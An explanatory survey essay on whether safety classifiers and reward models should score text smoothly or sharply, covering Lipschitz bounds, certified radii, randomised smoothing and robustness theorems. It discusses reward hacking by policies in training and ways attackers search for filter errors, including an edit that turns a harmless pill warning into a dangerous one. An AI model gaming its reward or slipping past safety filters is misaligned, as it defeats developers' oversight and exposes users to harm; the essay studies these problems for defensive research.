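# Should safety classifiers and reward models be smooth or sharply discontinuous?

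## What smooth and sharp mean for a safety score

A large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, writes text that its training has made likely, and some of that text is harmful or useless. Developers use two other models to control it. A safety classifier, or guardrail, such as Llama Guard or WildGuard, scores prompts and answers for harm while people use the product, so that the system can block any that score too high. Earlier, during training, a reward model scores the language model's answers for quality, and developers adjust the language model to write answers that score higher.

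Safety classifiers and reward models both turn text into a number, and their designers have some choice in how that number responds when the text changes. In a smooth design, a small change to the text moves the score only a little, while in a sharp design the score jumps at a threshold or takes only a few values. Researchers disagree about which design is harder to cheat.

A safety classifier computes a score, and the system compares that score with a threshold to make a yes-or-no decision. If the system blocks everything above 0.5, it blocks a prompt that scores 0.62 just as it blocks one that scores 0.99. A reward model normally has no threshold, because training uses the score itself. A change in scores that doesn't alter any of a classifier's decisions can therefore matter a great deal in a reward model.

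Each device also faces a search for its mistakes. People search for the classifier's mistakes by writing jailbreaks, inputs meant to get a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent. The language model in training, which specialists call the policy, finds the reward model's mistakes without any intent to, because training strengthens whatever scored well, including answers that scored well by mistake. The result is reward hacking, in which the proxy reward, the measurable reward used in training, goes up without the improvement it was meant to measure.

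NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine-learning systems by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. These two adversaries differ most in their knowledge. A member of the public may learn only whether the chatbot answered, while the training procedure receives the exact reward for every answer it samples.

### Where the reward comes from

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers collect comparisons between answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from a public dataset. Two models are asked who the president of South Africa is. One replies "Jacob Zuma", and the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political offices change hands. The human judge prefers the second answer.

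The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into numbers. It assumes that every answer has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If A's reward is two points higher, A has an 88% chance of being chosen, and equal rewards give 50%. Developers usually take a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train the whole model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. Adding ten points to every answer's reward would change none of the probabilities, so comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, not their absolute values, as Liu and colleagues point out.

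A reward model is most reliable on answers like those that people compared, and optimisation moves the policy away from such answers. Lambert (2025) describes typical results in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, such as long, confident answers that help no more than short ones, or rare tokens (the word fragments that language models read) repeated because the reward model overrates them. He also describes a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues, who split human preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimised a policy against the first model and tracked its scores from the second. After about 150,000 training samples, higher scores from the first model no longer came with higher scores from the second.

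The usual remedy is the KL penalty. Developers have the policy maximise

average reward − τ × KL(policy ‖ reference),

where the reference is usually the model as it stood before this stage of training and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average, over answers that the policy writes, of the logarithm of the policy's probability for the answer divided by the reference's probability. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows quickly when the policy favours answers that the reference would almost never give. Lambert describes it as the most popular control of its kind in 2026. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that some recent teams leave it out when a fixed rule, such as a check of the final answer to a maths problem, supplies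 the reward.

### Measuring smoothness

The standard measure is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in a function's output to change in its input. A score s has Lipschitz constant L if L is the smallest number for which

|s(x) − s(y)| ≤ L × d(x, y)

holds for every pair of inputs x and y, with d as the distance between them. For a differentiable score on ordinary vectors L is simply the steepest slope anywhere, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, set out. They use this to correct a value of 1 that earlier work had given for the sigmoid: its steepest slope, at the midpoint, is 1/4.

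A Lipschitz constant is meaningless without a stated distance. For example, a colour picture 224 pixels square consists of 150,528 numbers. If each number shifts by 0.01, the picture moves by 0.01 when distance means the largest single change, but by about 3.9 when it means Euclidean distance. A score with a constant of 1 under Euclidean distance can therefore have a constant as high as 388 under the largest-change distance.

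Neither measure fits raw text, which consists of discrete symbols and varies in length. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) measure distance by the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into another. One could also count tokens instead of characters, or use Euclidean distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. However, Kim and others showed that dot-product attention, the standard mechanism of the transformer networks behind current language models, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible embeddings, a result that Luo and colleagues review.

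People usually care about distance in meaning, which differs from all of these. "Do take these pills together" and "Do not take these pills together" are four keystrokes apart. Translating a dangerous request into French changes nearly every character but leaves the request just as dangerous. Lambert recalls that chat models of 2023 refused to explain how to kill a Linux process, a routine way of stopping a program, apparently because of the word "kill". Ackermann and colleagues' theory needs a distance between answers. They concede that one is difficult to define for language models, and suggest the model's internal representation as a candidate.

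### The certificate

A known Lipschitz constant gives a guarantee in two lines. Let the margin m be the gap between the score of an input x and the threshold. Any other input y at a distance below m/L satisfies

|s(y) − s(x)| ≤ L × d(x, y) < L × (m/L) = m,

so its score cannot have reached the threshold, and the decision stands. The distance m/L is a certified radius, a distance within which the decision provably does not change. Suppose that a text filter blocks above 0.5, that a prompt scores 0.95, and that one character edit can move the score by at most 0.2. The margin is 0.45 and the radius 2.25. Since nobody can make a quarter of an edit, Abad Rocamora and colleagues round down, and the prompt stays blocked under any two edits.

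*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) states the same certificate for a two-way image classifier with its threshold at zero. When a classifier chooses among several classes, the margin is the top class's score minus the runner-up's, multiplied by a factor that depends on how distance is measured. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives this factor as one half when distance means the largest change to any single input value, because the top score can fall while the runner-up's rises.

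The guarantee covers only whether the filter's decision is stable, not whether it is correct. A harmful prompt that the filter wrongly lets through by a wide margin also has a large certified radius, and a filter that blocks everything has an infinite one. Nor does a small certified radius prove that an attack exists nearby. Engineers rarely know L exactly, so they usually multiply the constants of a network's layers to get an upper bound. This bound can be far above the true value, which makes the certified radius far smaller than the distance at which an attack first succeeds. Designing a network to have a smaller L can also limit the functions it can represent.

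For a reward model, which has no threshold to protect, the inequality instead limits how much reward a policy can gain from a small change to its answer. To gain g more points, the policy must change its answer by a distance of at least g/L. The Lipschitz constant does not prevent many small changes in a row from adding up to a large gain.

### Four properties under one name

People who call a score smooth may mean any of four things.

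In one sense, a smooth score is insensitive, meaning that small changes to an input barely move the score compared with its margin. The certificate uses this property, which is a matter of degree.

Continuity is a much weaker condition. It requires only that the change in the score shrinks to zero as the change in the input does. The score σ(1000x) is continuous, yet it climbs from 0.007 to 0.993 as x moves from −0.005 to 0.005. Under edit distance, every score on text is continuous, even a lookup table of random numbers, because two different strings are always at least one edit apart.

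A score is graded if it can take many values. A graded score can still be discontinuous. For example, an image filter might compute a fine-grained score and add 0.3 once the average brightness passes a set level. A score with only two levels can be insensitive to small changes in the inputs that occur in practice, if the step between the levels is far from all of them.

The last property is usable gradients. A gradient gives the direction in which a score rises fastest, so an attacker who can compute it knows how to change the input to move the score. A two-level score has a gradient of zero everywhere except at the step, where the gradient is undefined. A continuous score can be almost as unhelpful to an attacker if it flattens out near 0 and 1.

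Someone attacking an image classifier with full access to it can use its gradients directly, whereas a policy trained against a reward model doesn't need the reward's gradient. In the procedure that Ackermann and colleagues use, the policy writes several answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the update makes each answer more or less probable depending on how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If every answer in the group gets the same reward, as can happen when developers divide the reward into a few levels, the update is zero.

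### Every decision jumps somewhere

None of the four properties can belong fully to the decision itself. If an image that a filter allows is gradually faded into one that it blocks, the decision changes from "allow" to "block" with no value in between. Somewhere along the fade, there is an image with both allowed and blocked images arbitrarily close to it. The same argument applies to any non-constant decision on a connected space of inputs, meaning one in which a continuous path leads from any input to any other. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) makes the related point that accuracy has no finite Lipschitz constant, because two outputs can be arbitrarily close together on opposite sides of the boundary, and one still counts as right and the other as wrong.

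Text is not connected in this sense, but one can still turn any harmless prompt into any harmful one a character at a time, and the decision flips at some edit along the way. If "allow" counts as 0 and "block" as 1, the decision has a Lipschitz constant of 1 per edit. With a threshold of 0.5, the margin is always 0.5, so the certified radius is half an edit. The constant is finite, but it doesn't guarantee that the decision stays the same after even one edit.

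So any useful filter's decisions must jump somewhere. People can still disagree about the shape of the score beneath the decision, where the jump lies relative to the inputs that matter, and how much of the score an adversary gets to see.

### One classifier at three steepnesses

A toy example separates these issues. Suppose the input is a single number x, and a filter blocks it whenever σ(kx) is above 0.5, where the positive number k sets the steepness. Since σ(kx) exceeds 0.5 exactly when x is positive, the filter blocks positive inputs and allows the rest, whatever k is. An attacker who starts at x = 0.5 must therefore lower x by 0.5 to get through.

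The certificate also gives this answer when applied to the logit, the number kx that the sigmoid maps into the range from 0 to 1. The logit's margin at x is k|x| and its Lipschitz constant is k. Raising k increases both in proportion, so their ratio stays at |x|. The same method gives a different result when applied to the sigmoid's output, whose Lipschitz constant is k/4.

| k | Score at x = 0.5 | Slope of the score there | Radius from the logit | Radius from the score |
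|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.622 | 0.235 | 0.5 / 1 = 0.5 | 0.122 / 0.25 = 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 0.066 | 5 / 10 = 0.5 | 0.493 / 2.5 = 0.20 |
| 100 | 1 − 2 × 10⁻²² | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 50 / 100 = 0.5 | 0.5 / 25 = 0.02 |

The last column shrinks because the bound gets looser, not because the filter becomes more fragile. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) show that dividing the output of any classifier with Lipschitz constant L by L gives a classifier with a constant of 1 and the same boundary, accuracy and resistance to attack. They argue that a Lipschitz limit constrains the slope of the score but not the shape of the boundary. The slope alone is therefore poor evidence of whether a decision is fragile or robust, since only the ratio of margin to slope matters.

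The feedback does change with k. At k = 1, moving x from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers the score from 0.622 to 0.599, so the attacker can tell that the move was in the right direction. At k = 100, both scores round to exactly 1 in ordinary double precision, so the attacker can't tell. This matters a lot with 150,528 dimensions, but hardly at all with one, where there are only two directions to try.

An attacker who can read the logit loses nothing, however, as happened with defensive distillation, an early defence for image classifiers. Its training procedure had the side effect of multiplying the logits by a large constant, which made the gradients vanish and a known attack fail. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) reports that dividing the logits by the same constant restored the gradients, and concludes that the network was no more secure than an ordinary one. This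 is an example of gradient masking, in which a defence looks strong only because it deprives the attacker of useful gradients, while the classifier's errors remain.

The example only covers changing k after training, when the boundary is already in place. During training, the steepness affects which boundary the network learns. Béthune and colleagues show this on artificial data in which each class had a large cluster with 90% of the weight and a small one with 10%. Networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 treated the small clusters as noise when the setting that corresponds to k was low, and fitted them when it was high.

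The value of k matters for a reward model, though not for a classifier. If x is the quality of an answer and σ(kx) is its reward, a policy can learn to prefer an answer of quality 0.5 to one of 0.4 at k = 1, but at k = 100 the two rewards are almost equal. Even plain rescaling changes what a policy learns. Maximising r/L − τ × KL is equivalent to maximising r − Lτ × KL, so dividing a reward by ten has the same effect as making the KL penalty ten times as strong. Béthune and colleagues confine their argument to classification for a similar reason, and grant that a Lipschitz limit has a clear drawback when the output values themselves matter.

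### The case for each design

A classifier score that is flat except for sharp jumps gives an attacker no gradient to follow, but its errors remain and can be found in other ways. The argument for smoothness is that a low Lipschitz constant together with a wide margin provably rules out errors within a stated distance of any correctly classified input, even under attacks that nobody has yet invented.

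Ackermann and colleagues assume that the true quality of an answer changes slowly as the answer changes. If a reward model gives very different scores to two nearly identical answers, it must then be wrong about the difference between them. They argue that reward hacking often means finding narrow peaks in the reward where this happens, such as a particular format that gets an automated judge to accept a wrong answer. A reward without narrow peaks has fewer such errors to exploit. It may still be too high across a broad range of answers where it changes gradually, a case they say their theory does not cover.

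The argument for sharpness is that it makes a scorer's mistakes harder to find. Someone searching for a mistake needs to know whether each attempt came closer than the last. A graded score gives them that information at every step, while a bare yes or no mostly withholds it. Lambert applies this argument to training. Reinforcement learning is a strong optimiser, and he expects it to exploit a reward more readily when the reward is smooth. A policy can raise a smooth score through many small changes that don't improve quality. If the reward has only a few levels, most of those changes don't raise the reward, so training doesn't reinforce them.

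Harm itself may also change sharply. The two sentences about the pills are four keystrokes apart, and if the pills are dangerous together, a filter should block one sentence and allow the other. A score that ignores four-keystroke changes must get one of them wrong. To get both right, the score has to cross the threshold within those four keystrokes, so the distances over which the two decisions hold cannot add up to more than four. A distance measure that tracked meaning would put the sentences far apart and remove the difficulty, but the theory of smooth scores for text still lacks one.

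## Theorems on what a Lipschitz bound guarantees and costs

The certificate m/L is only as useful as the upper bound on L that engineers can prove. Finding a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so no known algorithm computes it efficiently for every network.

### Bounds from the layers

A deep network applies its layers one after another, and their constants multiply. If one layer can triple the distance between two inputs and the next can double it, together they can lengthen it at most sixfold:

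Lip(g ∘ h) ≤ Lip(g) × Lip(h),

where g ∘ h means applying h and then g. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the constant under Euclidean distance is the matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which it lengthens any vector. The common activation function ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, has a constant of 1. The bound for the whole network is then the product of the matrix norms, as Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, set out.

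The product of the layers' norms is usually higher than the network's true Lipschitz constant, because consecutive layers may stretch different directions most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has norm 2, so the product is 4, but the true constant is 1 because the two layers together leave every input unchanged. Ten such pairs in a row still have a true constant of 1, but the bound grows to about a million.

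Orthogonal layers remove this mismatch. An orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects its input, so it preserves every length, and so does any product of such matrices. ReLU would still discard information between the layers, since it maps all negative numbers to zero. Béthune and colleagues replace it with GroupSort2, which takes the numbers two at a time and sorts each pair. Their networks have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 by construction. If such a network is a two-way classifier with a threshold of zero, an input that scores 0.3 has a certified radius of at least 0.3, without further computation.

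These bounds hold for any data, but they are stated in terms of distance between vectors. In a text classifier, those vectors are the token embeddings, and a small edit to the text can change them a lot. For example, deleting the second word of a long prompt shifts every later token, so nearly every position holds a different vector.

### Why attention has no global bound

In a transformer's attention layers, each token's new value is a weighted average over all the tokens in the sequence, with weights that depend on dot products between tokens. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) prove in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

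Their argument is easiest to follow when each token is a single number. Token i then gives token j a weight proportional to exp(a·xᵢ·xⱼ), where a is a learned constant. If xᵢ = 0, all N weights are equal and the output is the plain average. As xᵢ moves away from zero, the output changes at a rate of

a × (variance of the tokens) + 1/N.

When a = 1 and the three tokens are 0, c and −c, their variance is 2c²/3. The slope is 1 for c = 1, 67 for c = 10 and 6,667 for c = 100. The more the other tokens spread out, the faster a small change in xᵢ shifts the weight from an equal split onto one extreme token, and nothing limits the spread.

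Real embeddings come from a finite table, so they can't be arbitrarily large. Kim and colleagues note that attention does have a finite Lipschitz constant on a bounded set of inputs, though the constant depends on how large the set is. Luo and colleagues report that the known bounds also grow with sequence length. A text classifier therefore has a finite constant for prompts up to a given length, but the provable bound gets worse as prompts get longer.

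One remedy, from Kim and colleagues, is to compute attention weights from squared distances between tokens instead of dot products. They prove a Lipschitz bound that holds for inputs of any magnitude. Under Euclidean distance, the bound still grows with the number of tokens N, roughly as √N log N.

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) instead scale the dot products down further, cap the matrix norms after every training step and remove the normalisation layers. They also had to change the residual connections, which normally add a layer's input to its output, to take a weighted average instead. Even if each layer has a constant of 1, the sum can have a constant of 2, so the network's constant can double at every layer.

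Newhouse and colleagues' largest model had 145 million parameters. With a bound of 10, it predicted 21.2% of next tokens correctly on internet text, against 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. They matched the baseline only with four times as much training text and a bound of 10²⁶⁴. With that bound, a margin of 10 would certify a uselessly small radius of about 10⁻²⁶³. The true constant is probably far lower. Over a batch of 393,000 tokens, no internal value in the constrained model exceeded 160, whereas the baseline reached 148,480. The researchers conclude that progress may need a different architecture or something other than a global bound.

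### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid bounding the network at all. They add random Gaussian noise to the input many times, run the classifier on each noisy copy, and take the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common answer and p_B that of the runner-up. The majority answer then stays the same for every change to the input with Euclidean length below

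R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. With two classes this becomes σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). Suppose that σ = 0.5 and that an image filter blocks 99% of the noisy copies. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, the radius is 1.16. If the filter blocked only 90% of the copies, it would be 0.64.

Altering the image moves its cloud of noisy copies, but for a small move the old and new clouds largely overlap. Cohen and colleagues show that, among all classifiers that block at least the given share p_A of noisy copies of the original image, the one that blocks the fewest noisy copies of the altered image has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. With that classifier, a move of length δ reduces the share of blocked copies to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − δ/σ). In the example, a move of length 1 leaves at least 63% of the copies blocked, and the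 majority cannot flip until the length reaches 1.16. Nobody can prove a larger radius without knowing more about the classifier.

The theorem assumes nothing about the underlying classifier, which can be arbitrarily discontinuous. Averaging its outputs over the noise produces a smooth score. Cohen and colleagues point to a later result that Φ⁻¹ of the blocked share has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. The m/L certificate then gives 2.33 / (1/0.5) = 1.16, the same radius as before. A developer can therefore get a smooth score from a sharp classifier without building smoothness into the network.

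One drawback of this guarantee is the computation it requires. Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from samples, and their guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty. Proving a radius of 4σ takes on the order of 100,000 noisy copies of the input, even if the classifier gives the same answer on all of them. Their procedure also abstains when the vote is close, and an attacker can make the vote close without moving the input outside the certified radius. The designers of a safety system would have to decide whether to block or allow inputs on which the procedure abstains.

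Noise also hides detail, so a larger σ gives larger radii but less accurate answers. The guarantee is much weaker under other measures of distance. In an image of 150,528 numbers, a change of Euclidean length 1.16 could alter every number by only 0.003, which is less than one brightness step in an ordinary image file. Zhang and colleagues cite proofs that smoothing cannot do much better than this when distance is measured by the largest change to any one number.

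Gaussian smoothing requires no assumptions about the classifier, which is useful for text, but it certifies the wrong kind of distance. Text is discrete, so Gaussian noise can't be added to it directly. Adding the noise to embeddings certifies a distance between embeddings rather than a number of edits, so certificates for text randomise the words themselves.

### Any boundary, at the cost of margin

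Béthune and colleagues prove that requiring a small L need not change a classifier's decisions. For any two-way classifier whose allowed and blocked sets do not touch, there is a score with a Lipschitz constant of 1 that makes exactly the same decisions.

Béthune and colleagues use the example of the signed distance function, which scores each input by its distance to the boundary, with a plus sign on one side and a minus sign on the other. Moving an input by 0.1 can't change that distance by more than 0.1, so the Lipschitz constant is 1 however jagged the boundary is. The certificate is also exact, because the size of the score equals the distance to the nearest input that gets a different decision. They trained a 1-Lipschitz network to approximate this function for a nearly fractal snowflake shape. Another of their networks reached 99.96% accuracy on a set of images with random labels,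 and it could only have done so by memorising the labels.

A similar construction works for text under edit distance. Each sentence's score is half the number of edits to the nearest sentence of the opposite class, positive if the sentence is harmful and negative if not, so one edit changes the score by at most 1. But computing this score requires knowing the correct class of every sentence beforehand. Béthune and colleagues acknowledge the same obstacle for the signed distance function, which depends on an ideal classifier that nobody has.

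The drawback of a Lipschitz bound is that it limits the margin. If a harmful and a harmless input are 0.2 apart, a 1-Lipschitz score can give them +0.1 and −0.1 at best. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is −log σ(τs) for a correct score of size s, where σ is now the sigmoid and τ is a scaling factor that most software sets to 1. With τ = 1, scores of ±0.1 give a loss of 0.644, only slightly better than the 0.693 from guessing, even though both decisions are right. With τ = 100, the same scores give a loss of 0.00005.

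With τ = 1, classifying such close pairs correctly therefore reduces the loss very little, and training will get them wrong if that increases the margins of other inputs. Béthune and colleagues blame this default for much of the poor reputation of Lipschitz networks. As τ falls towards zero, training approaches the classifier with the largest average certificate, counting certificates on wrong answers as negative. Béthune and colleagues prove that this classifier can be wrong on almost half of all inputs even when the two classes don't overlap.

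Ordinary networks, by contrast, can always lower the cross-entropy by multiplying their scores by a larger number, so the loss approaches zero only as the Lipschitz constant goes to infinity. Standard training therefore pushes a classifier towards steep scores.

None of this helps a reward model, because a 1-Lipschitz score cannot differ between two answers by more than the distance between them, even if their true difference in quality is larger. Rescaling the score restores the difference but raises the Lipschitz constant L by the same factor.

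### Functions that common constructions cannot represent

Béthune and colleagues present their theorem as a correction to Huster and colleagues, who had argued that Lipschitz-based methods have representational limits. But Huster and colleagues direct their criticism at the product bound. They also prove by construction that if examples of different classes are always more than c apart, some function with Lipschitz constant 2/c classifies every example correctly and withstands any change smaller than c/2.

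Their main example is the absolute value |x|, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. A ReLU network can compute it exactly as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but the product of that network's layer norms is 2. They prove that no other ReLU network can compute |x| with a smaller product when distance means the largest change to any input value.

The proof uses the slope of the network's output along a straight line through the input space. For a network with a product bound of k, the sizes of all the changes in slope, plus the sizes of the slopes at the two far ends, add up to at most 2k. For |x|, the slope changes by 2, from −1 to 1, and the ends contribute 1 each. The total is 4, so k must be at least 2. A zigzag with nine turns and slopes of ±1 has a total of 20, so its product bound must be at least 10, although its true Lipschitz constant is still 1. An endless sine wave would need an infinite bound.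 An engineer who keeps the product bound low therefore also limits how often the score can rise and fall.

Zhang and colleagues show that choosing a better activation function isn't always enough. They study "standard" Lipschitz networks, in which every matrix has a norm of at most 1 and every activation function acts on one number at a time. They again measure distance as the largest change to any input value, and their data are strings of zeros and ones.

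Logical AND illustrates the problem. A classifier should answer yes only if all d inputs are 1. The minimum of the inputs is 1 in that case and 0 if any input is 0. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, so a threshold of 0.5 gives a certified radius of 0.5. A single neuron in a standard Lipschitz network has to divide a total weight of 1 among the inputs. If it averages them, its output is 1 when all the inputs are 1 and 1 − 1/d when one of them is 0. A threshold halfway between these values gives a certified radius of only 1/(2d), which is 0.005 for 100 inputs.

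Zhang and colleagues prove that for AND, OR and every other non-constant rule that depends only on how many of its d inputs are 1, there are data on which no standard Lipschitz network, however many layers it has, certifies a radius above 1/(2d). Networks that sort their inputs can escape this limit because sorting gives direct access to the minimum and maximum. GroupSort2, which sorts in pairs, needs a number of layers proportional to d for some rules on d inputs. A network whose neurons compute distances, measured by the largest change in any single input, can represent any such rule in two layers.

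These theorems are consistent with one another. Béthune and colleagues show that a suitable function exists, and they build their networks from orthogonal matrices and sorting. Huster and colleagues prove limits on what ReLU networks can do when the bound is computed in one particular way, and Zhang and colleagues prove limits on a family of networks that doesn't sort. In the AND example, the averaging neuron makes every decision correctly, as Béthune and colleagues' result implies, and its only failing is its small margin. A limit on L need not reduce accuracy, but a poor choice of components can make the certificates shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows.

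Text classifiers need rules like AND and OR. A prompt may be harmful if any one of its sentences is, or only if a chemical, a quantity and a purpose occur together. But the 1/(2d) limit applies to vectors when distance is measured by the largest change in any coordinate. Under edit distance, changing all d inputs takes d edits, so the theorem doesn't directly apply.

### How far apart the classes are

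No choice of components can overcome two inputs that are close together and need very different scores. If inputs x and y are a distance d apart and their scores must differ by at least g, then

g ≤ |s(x) − s(y)| ≤ L × d, so L ≥ g/d.

*Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) points out that if two training examples of different classes are very close, any classifier that gets both right must be steep near them. Whether a classifier can have a small L and still be accurate therefore depends on how close such pairs are.

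In standard image collections, images with different labels are not very close to each other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, searched four of these collections for the closest pair of training images with different labels. They measured distance as the largest difference in any pixel value and compared it with the size of change that researchers usually allow an attacker.

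| Image collection | Usual attack size | Closest pair with different labels | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 6.8 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 |

They first set aside three of SVHN's 73,257 images, which were either duplicates with conflicting labels or very noisy. Restricted ImageNet also had a few such images.

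They then prove that separation is enough. If classes are at least 2r apart, the score

f(x) = (distance to the negative class − distance to the positive class) / 2r

has a Lipschitz constant of 1/r near the data, and its sign is correct for every input within r of any example. The theorem works for any measure of distance. They conclude that the loss of accuracy in robust image classifiers comes from training methods and isn't inevitable. The measurements cover finite collections, however, and Yang and colleagues grant that rarer images of different classes may lie closer together.

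Text satisfies the theorem's assumptions only with a tiny r. For example, "How do I kill this process?" and "How do I kill this person?" differ by one word. If a filter should score them 0.05 and 0.95, and distance is counted in words, then L must be at least 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, each question has a margin of 0.45, so the certified radius is at most 0.45/0.9, or half a word. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover even a one-word change.

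This limit also applies to long prompts. Adding a ten-word request to the end of a harmless essay can make it a harmful prompt, and deleting those words makes it harmless again. So a filter that classifies both versions correctly cannot have a certified radius of ten word edits around either one, however long the essay is. The filter can still have certificates for a few edits around many prompts, as long as it allows for the places where one word changes whether a prompt is harmful.

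### Separation does not make the classifier learnable

Yang and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists, but not that it can be learned from examples. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) construct problems where a robust classifier exists but is hard to learn from examples.

With a million training examples, the construction uses inputs of 27 numbers. The first 26 are each +1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each of the 67 million combinations. The last number is tiny, but its sign always matches the label, so an ordinary classifier can use the sign alone and always be right. An attacker can erase the sign with a tiny change, so a robust classifier has to determine the label from the other 26 numbers. A million examples cover at most 1.5% of the combinations, and on the rest the classifier can do no better than chance.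 Averaged over all possible rules, no learning method gets more than 51% of answers right under attack, although a perfect robust classifier exists for every rule.

The construction is a worst case, since real labels don't follow arbitrary rules. Prach and Lampert argue that photographs pose some of the same problem, because CIFAR-10 images contain faint patterns that help ordinary classifiers but are too weak for robust ones to use. They also trained 1-Lipschitz networks that fitted the CIFAR-10 training images with a certified margin but did much worse on new images. Huster and colleagues had earlier found equally weak certificates on training and test images, and inferred that their networks were not expressive enough. Prach and Lampert's result suggests that well-designed networks no longer have that limit and are instead held back by a lack of data.

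A similar choice can arise in training a text filter. A slang term for a drug may predict harmful requests very well in the training data, but an attacker can replace it with a synonym. To withstand this substitution, the filter must learn what makes the request harmful, which takes far more varied examples than learning the term.

### Too much stability is also a weakness

A filter can also be too stable. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes sensitivity attacks, which change a classifier's decision without changing the input's true class, from invariance attacks, which change the true class without changing the decision. Certificates rule out only sensitivity attacks, and they can guarantee that an invariance attack succeeds.

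Tramèr and colleagues tested this on a digit classifier that another team had certified as 87% accurate under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. They altered images within that limit to make people see a different digit, and counted a success when at least 70% of the human judges agreed on the new one. An automatic method succeeded on 37% of images, and manual editing on 88%. The classifier's label matched the human judges' on 60% of the automatically altered images and 12% of those altered by hand. The certificate was mathematically correct, but it guaranteed the original label even for images that now showed a different digit.

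This seems to conflict with the wide separation that Yang and colleagues found among digits. Part of the explanation is that 0.4 is slightly more than half of their closest distance of 0.737, so the certified regions around two digits could overlap. But Tramèr and colleagues also edited images by hand within a limit of 0.3, which is less than half that distance, and changed the human label of 26% of them. Yang and colleagues measured distances between images in the data set, but people can recognise many digits that are not in it. The separation of a data set can therefore overstate how far apart the classes are.

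The trouble would disappear with a measure of distance under which every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification problem. With it, one could classify every input correctly by keeping one labelled example of each class and giving each new input the label of the nearest example. This argument doesn't depend on the kind of data, so it applies to text as well as images, and a distance that perfectly tracked harm would be as hard to construct as a perfect safety classifier.

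An invariance attack on a safety filter starts from a harmless prompt. Suppose the filter is certified to treat "Do not take these pills together" as harmless after any edit of up to five keystrokes. Deleting "not" and a space takes four keystrokes and makes the sentence dangerous, so the filter is guaranteed to allow the dangerous version. A large certified radius around harmless prompts is therefore risky wherever a few edits can change the meaning. The risk is less serious around harmful prompts, because a filter that is too stable there blocks some harmless questions but doesn't let harmful ones through. Developers could reasonably ask for larger radii around harmful prompts than around harmless ones.

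### Smooth fits need more parameters

The remaining cost is size. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that a network needs far more parameters to fit noisy data smoothly than to fit them at all. Let n be the number of training examples, d the number of values in each input and p the number of parameters. If a network fits the labels more closely than the noise in them should allow, by an amount ε, then

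Lip(f) ≳ ε × √(nd/p),

where ≳ means "at least, up to constant and logarithmic factors". To keep the Lipschitz constant from growing, p must be at least of the order of nd, whereas about n parameters are enough for an arbitrary fit. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, each with 3,072 values, that means roughly 150 million parameters instead of 50,000.

On high-dimensional data of the kind Bubeck and Sellke assume, a smooth function has almost the same value nearly everywhere, so the chance that a given smooth function fits the random errors in n labels is roughly exp(−ndε²/L²). A network with p parameters can represent about exp(p) noticeably different functions. For one of them to fit the errors, p must be at least about ndε²/L², and solving for L gives the formula.

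The assumption about the data, called isoperimetry, requires any Lipschitz function of a random input to stay close to its average with very high probability, as happens with high-dimensional Gaussian data. Mixtures of such distributions also qualify. The network's output must also vary smoothly with its parameters, and the parameters can't be enormous.

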